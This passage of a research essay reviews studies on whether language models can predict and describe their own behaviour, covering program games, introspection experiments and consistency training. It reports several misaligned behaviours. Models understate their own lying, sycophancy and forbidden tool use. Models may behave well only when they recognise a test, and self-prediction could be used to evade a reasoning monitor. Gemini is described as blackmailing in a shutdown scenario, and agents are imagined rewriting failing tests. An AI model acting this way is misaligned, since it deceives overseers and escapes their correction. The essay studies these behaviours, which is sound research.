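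In both experiments, the programs played repeated games, where the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even between players who can't read each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by including some single-move games. In this experiment, o4-mini rewrote each player's program in response to the other's code. The players quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, but in a harder task, collecting food together on a grid, their results were unstable and got worse in the later stages. The players always want the same outcome in these games, so the experiment shows that models can coordinate by reading code, but it doesn't test whether reading removes the temptation to defect. None of the experiments varied how much the models or their programs knew about themselves.

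### Weighing the two

The programs differ much more in what they need to know about themselves than in whether they can cooperate:

| Program | What it must know about itself | What it must learn about the other | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | its own text | whether the text is identical | one comparison | any harmless difference leads to defection |
| Proof-based FairBot | its own rule, to use in proofs | a proof that the other cooperates | a possibly enormous search | cannot deal with programs too complex to prove things about |
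| ε-grounded FairBot | its own text, to pass on | what the other does when run | 1/ε runs on average against a copy | breaks down with three or more players |
| Similarity-based program | nothing | one number | depends on the measure | the measure may miss what matters |
| Always-fair program in the $3 game | nothing | nothing | none | anyone who doesn't need to reward it can exploit it |

The evidence suggests that cooperation depends more on being readable by others than on self-knowledge. If both players can change their behaviour without being detected, cooperation isn't an equilibrium, however well they know themselves. Agents with a reflective oracle can predict both players' moves and still defect, so self-knowledge isn't sufficient even when each player can find out what the other will do. The always-fair program shows that self-knowledge isn't always necessary either.

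Being readable is not enough. CooperateBot is as readable as a program can be, and DefectBot scores 5 against it every time. At least one player's behaviour has to depend on what it finds out about the other, and depend on it strongly enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. The figure of two thirds comes from applying this requirement to the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are an exception to the case for readability, because they cooperate with likely copies of themselves without reading any code. Causal decision theorists would call this a mistake. Their cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't rule it out.

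A more serious objection is that program games leave the self-knowledge to whoever submits the program. A player who chooses the ε-grounded FairBot over DefectBot has to know that the first will earn 3 against a copy of itself and the second only 1.2. This requires forecasting what the program will do. The forecast is about a product if a company is choosing software, but it is a self-prediction if an agent is choosing a rule for itself. That self-prediction is conditional, since it covers how the agent would respond to each kind of opponent. The results therefore show that an agent can carry out a cooperative rule without predicting itself, but not that it can choose such a rule well without self-prediction.

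The results also assume that an agent can show others something that reveals what it will do, but a reader can learn little about a language model's behaviour from its code. Others could run the model, if its developer lets them, but it might behave differently when it recognises a test. Someone who can neither predict the model from its code nor run it has to rely on its record and on what it says it will do, and those statements are useful only if the model can predict itself.

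## Do language models' accounts of themselves predict what they do?

When asked what it would do if a test kept failing, a coding agent will give a fluent answer. Researchers have compared many such answers with what the models went on to do. Their results are empirical measurements of particular models, and they concern self-prediction and the behavioural sense of self-consistency. The models tested so far mostly repeat themselves reliably, but their accounts reveal little about how they in particular behave.

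### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own replies to prompts. For example, a model might be shown an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. It had to answer immediately, without working anything out in writing. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its reply with the prediction. They asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could just continue the sentence without answering the question about itself.

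At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 questions about their own replies. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of prompt not in this training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers also trained each model on the same facts about a different model. GPT-4o then predicted Llama 3.1 70B's replies with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's replies with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4%. Training on more examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning that they can use information about it that another model can't learn from the examples.

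In a further test, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it replied to other prompts. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by simulating itself, working out its reply internally and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long. They could not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are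 you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The training also did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

The advantage that Binder and colleagues found may have another explanation. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its predictions of a reply may match its own reply best even if it has no special information about itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model should be compared with one that is nearly identical to it. They tested 21 open models, including versions of the same model trained from different random seeds.

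In one experiment, Song and colleagues measured which of two words each model assigned a higher probability of coming next in a text, then asked the model which word was the better continuation. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found no such advantage. A second experiment, on which of two sentences was grammatical, gave the same result, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in that experiment.

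Song and colleagues showed that an advantage over a dissimilar model is weak evidence of privileged access. They did not repeat Binder's experiment, since they did not fine-tune their models or ask them to predict future replies. Their objection matters less for planning than for an outsider deciding whether to ask the agent or some other model, because an agent can use an accurate forecast of its own behaviour even if a very similar model could have made the same one.

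Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a self-prediction advantage without fine-tuning. They gave models four tasks:

- predict a particular word, up to the tenth, in a reply they had yet to write
- work out which of five versions of a question had produced one of their own replies
- write clues that would let a fresh copy of the same model guess a secret word
- predict which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it

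Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the comparison is again between different models, so similarity could explain this result too. Some tasks were also less informative than others. For example, nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues, so that task showed hardly any difference between them.

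The ethical dilemmas are the closest test of what a planner needs, because the model has to forecast a decision it hasn't yet thought through. Naphade and colleagues had each model reason about a dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. Then they asked for an immediate forecast of that choice and, separately, an immediate answer to the dilemma. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues call this definitive evidence that models have access to their longer-term behaviour.

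That conclusion is too strong, because their measure of closeness, KL divergence, heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, but gives it a probability of 99% when answering immediately. The divergence is about 0.78. A forecast of 50% has a divergence of only about 0.08, even though it gives no information about which option the model prefers. GPT-5.2's forecasts might therefore look better only because they are less certain. Naphade and colleagues also found that when another model, Qwen3-32B, was asked for a forecast, its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that asking for a forecast makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, it may improve the model's first answer without using any self-knowledge.

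### Predicting a tendency

To sincerely promise to stop and ask whenever a test fails, an agent has to know how it tends to behave across many future situations, which takes more than predicting a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this kind of self-prediction on nine evaluations. Most measured some form of bad behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, or breaking an airline's rules because a customer keeps insisting. One measured accuracy on exam questions.

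The study covered twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of these three tested with and without written reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before testing them once on data they had set aside. Of the thirteen claims, nine held, one held partly, and three failed.

The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the behaviour occurred in each. In the test of giving up correct answers, for example, the conditions were academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each condition and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model scored 0 if it predicted the same rate everywhere, as Llama 3.3 70B did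 when it predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject.

In their most important comparisons, Blandfort and Pawar either asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" or used other models' answers about themselves to predict the behaviour of the model under test. If a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour, its answers about itself should predict that behaviour better than either alternative.

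| Information given | Whose answers or behaviour made the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | the model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | the model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | the model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The same record | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
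| The exact test questions | the model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | the model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | other models, about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| None | other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models could hardly predict their own behavior when asked directly. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped about as much when the question was about AI agents in general, and the small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. A model's record was also more useful to Claude Sonnet 4 than to the model itself.

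The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual mistakes, so it doesn't prove that each of them described the tested model more accurately than that model described itself. A fairer test compares one model's answers with several models' behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar did this, a model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they described other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

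On exam questions, the models behaved nearly alike, so poor self-prediction there is unsurprising. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to a particular model, because all the models found the same subjects hard. For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 97%, yet the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with their behavior, even when they were given the exact test material. However, they saw only the start of each conversation, so they may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast.

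The answers may contain a little self-knowledge. After allowing for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Direct self-reports correlated at only 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. The 0.12 is an upper estimate of self-knowledge, because it also includes any useful information the model got from the questions that other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

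### Steady but uninformative

The models described themselves consistently, even though their descriptions correlated only weakly with their behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, the reliability of the answers was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Random answering therefore does not explain the low correlations.

The models' self-reports also agreed with one another. On demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other but only 0.35 with the behaviour of the model giving the report. Every model said it would never use forbidden tools, whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 at both settings did not use them in the final test. Most of the others did, and the self-reports of the models that could be scored were on average 42 percentage points too low. Blandfort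 and Pawar think models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about them, and repeat it in the first person.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may help explain why these descriptions are so steady. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) found that post-training made models' answers to personality questionnaires more stable, but the answers still did not reliably predict behaviour. Giving a model a persona also changed its answers much more consistently than it changed its behaviour.

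Larger models' self-reports did not clearly predict their behavior better than smaller models' did. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for the smaller models. The uncertainty ranged from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, those that scored better on exam questions tended to give better self-reports, but this trend was not statistically significant. Written reasoning improved some models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. These results may not apply to the stronger models released since.

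### The flattering bias

On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were shown the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever a question mentioned them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, though they had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates.

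More detail could make the bias worse. One evaluation offered extra points for exam answers that the model believed were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the extra points 75% of the time when the researchers described the test only in general terms, and 0% of the time when they explained exactly how it worked.

The wording of the question seems to matter because models often answer "Would you do this?" with a policy, such as "I would not", and give a figure of exactly 0. When asked about a typical AI assistant, the same models are more likely to estimate a frequency. In one comparison, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

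Liu and Price's breakfast guest also answers with a decision, but he can then make his answer true by ordering the toast. A language model answers in one conversation and acts in another, where it may have no memory of what it said. Its policy can predict its behaviour only if something else makes it follow the same policy in both conversations.

### Evidence of real self-knowledge

The strongest evidence that models can report a tendency comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as flats, refrigerators or holidays. The options varied in five features, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. Macbeth, who was buying a flat, might strongly prefer high ceilings and mildly dislike floor space. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o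 and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

The models learned to choose much as the characters would. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked them to imagine choosing as Macbeth and report how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. For the original models, which hadn't learned from the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

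Fine-tuning on examples of correct reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, even for characters not in the examples. This training also helped the models report the weights behind choices they had never learned through fine-tuning, raising those correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

These figures are far better than the 0.04 for direct self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's study, perhaps because the tests differ. Plunkett's models had just seen many examples of one narrow kind of choice, and they had to report five specific numbers, none of which could make them look bad. Blandfort and Pawar asked about behaviour that models had acquired through ordinary training, and much of that behaviour was unflattering. Plunkett's result shows that models can learn to describe a tendency accurately, but not that they can already describe the tendencies that matter most.

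In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for self-knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the pattern associated with a concept and added it to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models while asking whether they noticed an injected "thought". With the right strength and position, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected their output, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

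Lindsey also inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant to say the word. This suggests that the model's account of its intentions depended partly on its earlier internal state. It also shows that someone who can alter that state can make a model misreport what it intended. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that models still usually fail such tests.

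*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions that a test of introspection should meet. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. It must also come from a representation of the model's own processing, not just from the processing itself. The paper illustrates the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain internal numbers become too large. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing the model's processing.

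Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition because the injected pattern is not in the text. To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. They couldn't test the Claude models this way, so they used openly available ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often reported the prompts as injections too. They couldn't tell injections from these prompts even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may simply notice that something is unusual, although Claude might behave differently.

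They consider Plunkett's study the most carefully controlled positive result, but it doesn't establish whether the second condition is met. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model later recalled without examining how it was choosing. Binder's results have a similar limitation. A model that simulates its reply and reads off the second character uses internal information, but it doesn't have to represent its own processing. The same applies to the word predictions in *Me, Myself, and π*. Naphade and colleagues banned written reasoning to prevent simulation, but this doesn't stop a model from simulating its reply internally.

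An agent can plan without meeting the second condition. If Professor Procrastinate correctly expects to put off his review, he can decline it whether he learned this by examining his mind or by remembering his last three reviews. For planning, the main weakness of Lindsey's experiment is that a model that notices an unusual concept in its activations still has to work out what it will do next week.

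### What planning and commitment need

Getting better at predicting single replies does not seem to make a model better at predicting its tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning models on their own measured rates improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

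Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. A model computes its reply to a particular prompt when it reads that prompt, so training only has to teach it to report something it has already computed. The model never computes how often it gives way to pressure across a thousand conversations, though it could estimate this by imagining many conversations and averaging the results. The method that used the exact questions came close to this by asking about up to 20 questions one at a time and averaging the answers, but it still reached only 0.24. Binder's training raised Llama's score on that method only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.50. Plunkett's finding that training on some reports improves others is some evidence against the hypothesis.

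Predicting a single reply has limited uses because, as Binder and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know a model's reply can just run the model. Self-prediction would be most useful to the model while it is writing. A model that foresees an unwanted sentence could avoid writing it, though Naphade and colleagues warn that it could also use this ability to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning.

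Planning usually requires predicting a longer stretch of behaviour. The professor has to know how likely he is to finish a review after weeks of other temptations, which is similar to predicting the long replies that Binder's models could not predict. He also needs a reasonably accurate probability, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee one. If every estimate were 30 points too high, the correlation would not change, but the plans could be badly wrong. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, direct self-reports were off by 25 percentage points on average, and across all nine evaluations they were 19 points too low.

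Suppose the professor has a 50% chance of failing to write the review but understates it by 19 points. He then estimates his chance of success at 69%, above the 60% he needs, so he accepts when he should have declined. A model that planned using its self-reports could make the same mistake, most often about the behaviour it understated most.

To make a commitment, an agent must predict its own tendencies in a way that others can rely on. A model's word is not enough for this. In the reports about forbidden tools, models that never used the tools and models that often did all said they would never use them, so asking them would not help someone choose between them. Bennett's free promises failed for a similar reason: a player who intended to exploit the other could make the same promise as one who didn't.

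Other models' behaviour is often better evidence of what a model will do than the model's own account, with an average correlation of 0.53. But predicting from other models failed on the airline's rules, where models differed most from one another, and no method in the study reached 0.25 there. In such cases, people who need to rely on a model have to test its behaviour directly or restrict what it can do. For example, an airline can remove its agent's access to the booking system, so that it doesn't need to predict whether the agent would break the rules.

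## Can an agent make its self-description true by acting on it?

A coding agent that promises to stop and ask when a test fails, but often rewrites the test instead, has described itself inaccurately. Its developer could train it either to describe itself more accurately or to keep the promise. Training it to keep the promise seems to remove the conflict between self-prediction and self-consistency, because an agent that always does what it said it would do is both consistent and right about itself. Similarly, someone who has told her friends that she runs every morning may run partly to keep that true. The evidence on whether this works for AI agents comes from measurements on language models and several arguments, and it concerns self-consistency in the behavioural sense.

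### Changing the description or the behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency directly. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. If one user says that the flavouring MSG is safe and another says that it is harmful, a model can agree with both, and each answer may look fine by itself. To catch the problem, the training has to compare the two answers. For related inputs x₁ and x₂ and the model's outputs y₁ and y₂, Pres and colleagues use a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), which might be 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version of their proposal, training maximises

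L + λ · E[φ],

where L is the usual training score, E[φ] is the average of φ over the outputs the model might produce, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

One input can be a question about the model itself, such as "What do you do when a test keeps failing?", and the other a real failing test. Training can then raise the score by changing either the description to match the behaviour or the behaviour to match the description. Pres and colleagues expect each change to help the other, since well-behaved models should be easier to describe and models that describe themselves well should be easier to control.

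The consistency score does not favour good behaviour, however. Suppose a coding agent says that it would ask the user with probability s, and when a test fails it really asks with probability a. Otherwise it says that it would rewrite the test, or rewrites it. Its statement and its action disagree with probability

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)a.

If the agent always says that it would ask but asks only 60% of the time, its words and actions disagree 40% of the time. They never disagree if it always says it would ask and does, or always says it would rewrite the test and does, so both get the same score. If s and a both start above one half, every small step towards asking improves the score, and if both start below one half, every small step towards rewriting does. Only the rest of the training, represented by L, can make asking better than rewriting.

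### What happened when researchers tried both

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested both kinds of training, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their first experiment changed only the descriptions. The model learned to imitate 100 imaginary biased coins by writing strings of heads and tails. For half the coins, the training also included the probability of heads. The model could imitate the other half too, but was bad at saying how biased they were.

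The researchers then took 40 of these other coins and rewarded the model for stating biases that matched its own flips. On the ten held-back coins, the match between stated biases and flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than naming the average bias every time. A model that had learned the correct biases of the 40 coins directly did about as well on the held-back coins, at 0.62. So a model can learn to state its own odds from its own behaviour, at least for coins.

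The reward in this experiment was the logarithm of the probability of the flips under the stated bias. This works for training descriptions, because stating the true frequency gets the highest reward on average, but it would not work for training behaviour. Suppose an agent says it asks 60% of the time, and training rewards each action according to the probability the agent gave it. Asking always gets a higher reward than rewriting, so the agent learns to ask every time, and its stated 60% becomes false. Pres and colleagues avoided this by training only the descriptions and adding a term that kept the flips as they were.

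Their second experiment was about refusals. The model described in a few sentences its rule for handling a type of request, such as requests about private information, and separately responded to real requests of that type. Eight copies of the same Llama model, instructed to take different moral views, judged whether each response followed the stated rule. The researchers trained the rules, the responses or both. In all three cases, the judges rated the responses as more consistent with the rules, even for types of request left out of the training.

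To find out whether the rules predicted anything, the researchers asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to guess whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Gemini guessed with and without seeing the rule. The researchers then calculated

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If Gemini were right 80% of the time without the rule, a gain of 0.81 would raise its accuracy to about 96%, and a gain of −0.29 would lower it to about 74%. In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its rule, and the researchers checked whether the model refused them.

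| What the training changed | Gain from reading the rule | Refusals where the rule implied one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| The rules | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| The responses | −0.29 | 62% |

When the training changed only the responses, the judges thought the responses fitted the rules better, but the rules became less useful for predicting refusals of borderline requests. This is weak evidence that an agent can become more consistent by changing its conduct while its self-description becomes a worse forecast. It is weak because results on the second test improved and because Gemini, not the model itself, made the predictions. How much a rule helped also depends on how easily Gemini could guess without it, which may have changed as the model's behaviour changed. Pres and colleagues think the rules stayed too vague, so Llama and Gemini could read them differently.

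Acting on a stated rule may not have caused the improvement in the second test. The researchers also trained a version of the model to give responses it would endorse, without showing the judge any rule, and that version did slightly better.

Training only the rules made them much better forecasts, but sometimes by making them less informative. For requests about AI capabilities and human control over AI, the model's rule after training was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems, describe suicide methods or give instructions for physical harm. When a user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects came first, the model wrote one. This did not break the rule, but nobody could have predicted it from the rule. All eight judges found that the model had followed its rule, although they had been instructed to reject any rule that was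 irrelevant to the request.

In earlier attempts, models often gave "be safe" as their principle for everything. A model that says it refuses every request, and does, is also perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues call these cases trivial fixed points. To avoid them, they asked for specific criteria, penalised needless refusals and mixed in ordinary instruction-following training. Training the responses then cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

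The *Position* paper, published three months earlier, had warned of such degenerate solutions. In it, Pres and colleagues also worry about "harmful rigidity" in tasks where the right response depends on context. For example, an agent that has promised always to ask might wake its user at night to ask about a missing comma. The researchers say nobody yet knows when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model rigid.

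Pres and colleagues also worry about the self-model that consistency training might produce. The most compact way for a model to be consistent across many situations may be to represent "who I am" and "what I tend to do". That representation could help it recognise when its developers are testing it and behave well only then. The researchers still think consistency would make oversight easier overall, because a model that describes itself faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. But training can compare a description only with observed behaviour, so a model that behaves well whenever it is checked can describe itself as well behaved and get a perfect score.

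### A record that goes out of date

It is hard to train a model's description of itself without also changing its behaviour, because both depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Blandfort and Pawar measured the side effects of training four models, each on its own records.

They first gave each model yes-or-no questions from 151 categories and measured its bias towards "yes". If a model is more likely to endorse a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is, the difference is its bias. For training, they showed each model some example questions, asked how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "yes", and gave its measured rate as the correct answer. They then tested it on 40 categories that the training had left out, comparing its predictions with its behaviour both before and after the training. The first three columns of figures are correlations:

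| Model | Before training | After, with its new behaviour | After, with its old behaviour | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but Qwen's predictions ended up fitting its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so they partly described the model before it changed. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama's predictions also partly described its old behaviour, which changed most, but they correlated more strongly with its new behaviour than with its old. Llama's predictions could still be wrong about the size of its bias.

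The obvious remedy is to measure the behaviour again, retrain the original model on the new record, and repeat until nothing changes. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. Whether more rounds would help depends on how strongly the record affects behaviour. Suppose a model trained on a record of r% ends up answering "yes" (40 + r/2)% of the time. A model that starts at 60% moves to 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%, and approaches 80%, where the record and the behaviour agree. If changing the record by one point changed the behaviour by more than one point, each round would instead move the model further from the value where the two agree.

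Even when the process settles, nobody has chosen the result. If "yes" means agreeing with a user's mistake, the model in this example has learned to predict itself accurately by becoming 20 points more agreeable.

Some of the improvement in the real models came from their behaviour becoming more typical. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But the average behaviour of other models, which doesn't depend on Llama's self-reports, also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, with a gain of 0.13. For Gemma, the two gains were 0.41 and 0.12. If a model describes itself as a typical AI assistant, its description becomes more accurate when its behaviour becomes more typical, even if it has learned nothing about itself.

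### Actions as beliefs that come true

In all these experiments, researchers intervened to make a model's behaviour and its self-description agree. The blog post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* proposes that a system built to predict makes them agree by itself whenever it acts. The post defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor believes them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because whenever I believe that I will grab the glass, I do. Ismael similarly views decisions as predictions that help to bring themselves about, but the post uses the idea to define action, and its agent needs no separate goal or reward.

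In the post's account, goals are beliefs that the agent considers probable and that depend on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal because the agent expects it and it depends on the agent grabbing the glass. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it would happen anyway, and neither is "I will freeze", because the agent doesn't expect it.

The simple definition of an action as a self-fulfilling belief is too broad. Believing "I will be hydrated" makes it more likely, but being hydrated is a result of drinking, not an action. The post therefore counts as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the others affect the agent's body or output. It also acknowledges that its account of goals leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. It suggests treating these as persistent biases in favour of a belief, so that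 other beliefs, such as those about training and diet, have to adjust to fit it. There is still no full mathematical model.

The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind researchers found sometimes behaved unethically even after recognising that its situation was artificial. It did so about a quarter of the time when it thought it was being evaluated. In one test, an AI system was about to be deleted and had access to blackmail material. Gemini recognised the set-up as a safety test and remarked, "This perfectly fits the scenario." On the post's interpretation, Gemini works out which continuation would make the most sense and then produces it. If that is right, Gemini's self-prediction was accurate because Gemini acted on it, and it also caused the misbehaviour. But a model that had learned to play along with fiction would do the same, so the example doesn't show whether Gemini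 chooses only by prediction.

A belief can also make itself more likely without making itself true. Suppose Professor Procrastinate has a 20% chance of writing his review if he is sure that he won't, and a 40% chance if he is sure that he will. His confidence doubles his chances, so by the simple definition "I will write the review" is an action. Yet if he is sure that he will write it, he will be wrong more often than not. If his chance rises steadily with his confidence q, it is 20% + 0.2q, and the only accurate forecast is 25%. That is below the 60% he needs, so he should still decline. An agent can make its self-description true by believing it only if its behaviour follows its beliefs closely, as it does with a glass of water.

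Some self-fulfilling beliefs don't seem to be actions. Someone convinced that they will lie awake tonight is more likely to do so, but they don't decide to lie awake. The restriction to the smallest set may exclude such cases, though this is hard to check without the mathematical model.

### True self-predictions that leave an agent worse off

When an agent's behaviour closely follows its beliefs, its self-prediction can be accurate, consistent and stable but still bad for the agent. For example, an agent might choose each day between taking 1 and investing. An investment pays 3 the next day, but only if the agent invests again that day. The agent cares equally about today and tomorrow. It keeps no record of what it did yesterday, so it has to rely on its general beliefs about itself.

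If the agent believes "I always invest", it expects yesterday's investment to pay 3 today and today's investment to pay 3 tomorrow. Taking the 1 would lose it both payments, so it invests, and its belief is true. If it believes "I never invest", it expects no payment today, and it expects to take the 1 tomorrow, which would make an investment today worthless. So it takes the 1, and its belief is again true. Over the first 30 days, the agent gets 87 if it always invests and 30 if it never does.

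Both beliefs are fixed points. The agent that never invests is in a self-distrusting equilibrium, in which it does badly every day because it correctly expects to do badly the next day. Assigning a probability to investing doesn't help it much. If it thinks that it invests on a fraction p of days, investing is worth 3p today and 3p tomorrow, so it invests if 6p is more than 1. An agent that starts with p at 20% will invest every day, and one that starts at 10% never will. Each can then correct its estimate to match its behaviour, after which neither has to change its behaviour or its estimate to be accurate.

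A record of its choices would give the distrustful agent a reason to invest. If it invested today and could see this tomorrow, it would get 3 by investing again and only 1 by not investing. It would therefore invest tomorrow, even if it intended never to invest after that, so giving up 1 today would earn it 3. With a record, the agent would keep refusing to invest only if it applied the rule "I never invest" without working out what it would do after investing once. It would correctly predict that it won't invest, but like Wyeth's excellent swimmer who stays on the shore, it would never discover that it was wrong about what would happen if it tried.

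*On Defecting On Yourself* describes a similar trap for someone who is terrified of poisoned food. Testing a meal is a small nuisance, so it seems worth doing each time. Where poisoning is rare, the person would rather never test than always test, but they would most like to test just this once and never again. However, testing today gives their future self good reason to doubt that they will stop, so the only stable patterns are testing every meal and testing none.

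### Consistent mistakes

An agent can also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked a model to produce something that met a requirement, then asked it whether its output did. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. They ran 3,951 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, covering 491 concepts.

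Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the results with realistic medical cases in which doctors had confirmed mistakes by language models. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for how well each model did on medical exam questions. They estimate that a model that repeated 30% of the mistakes would repeat about 35% if its consistency rose from 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A link this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

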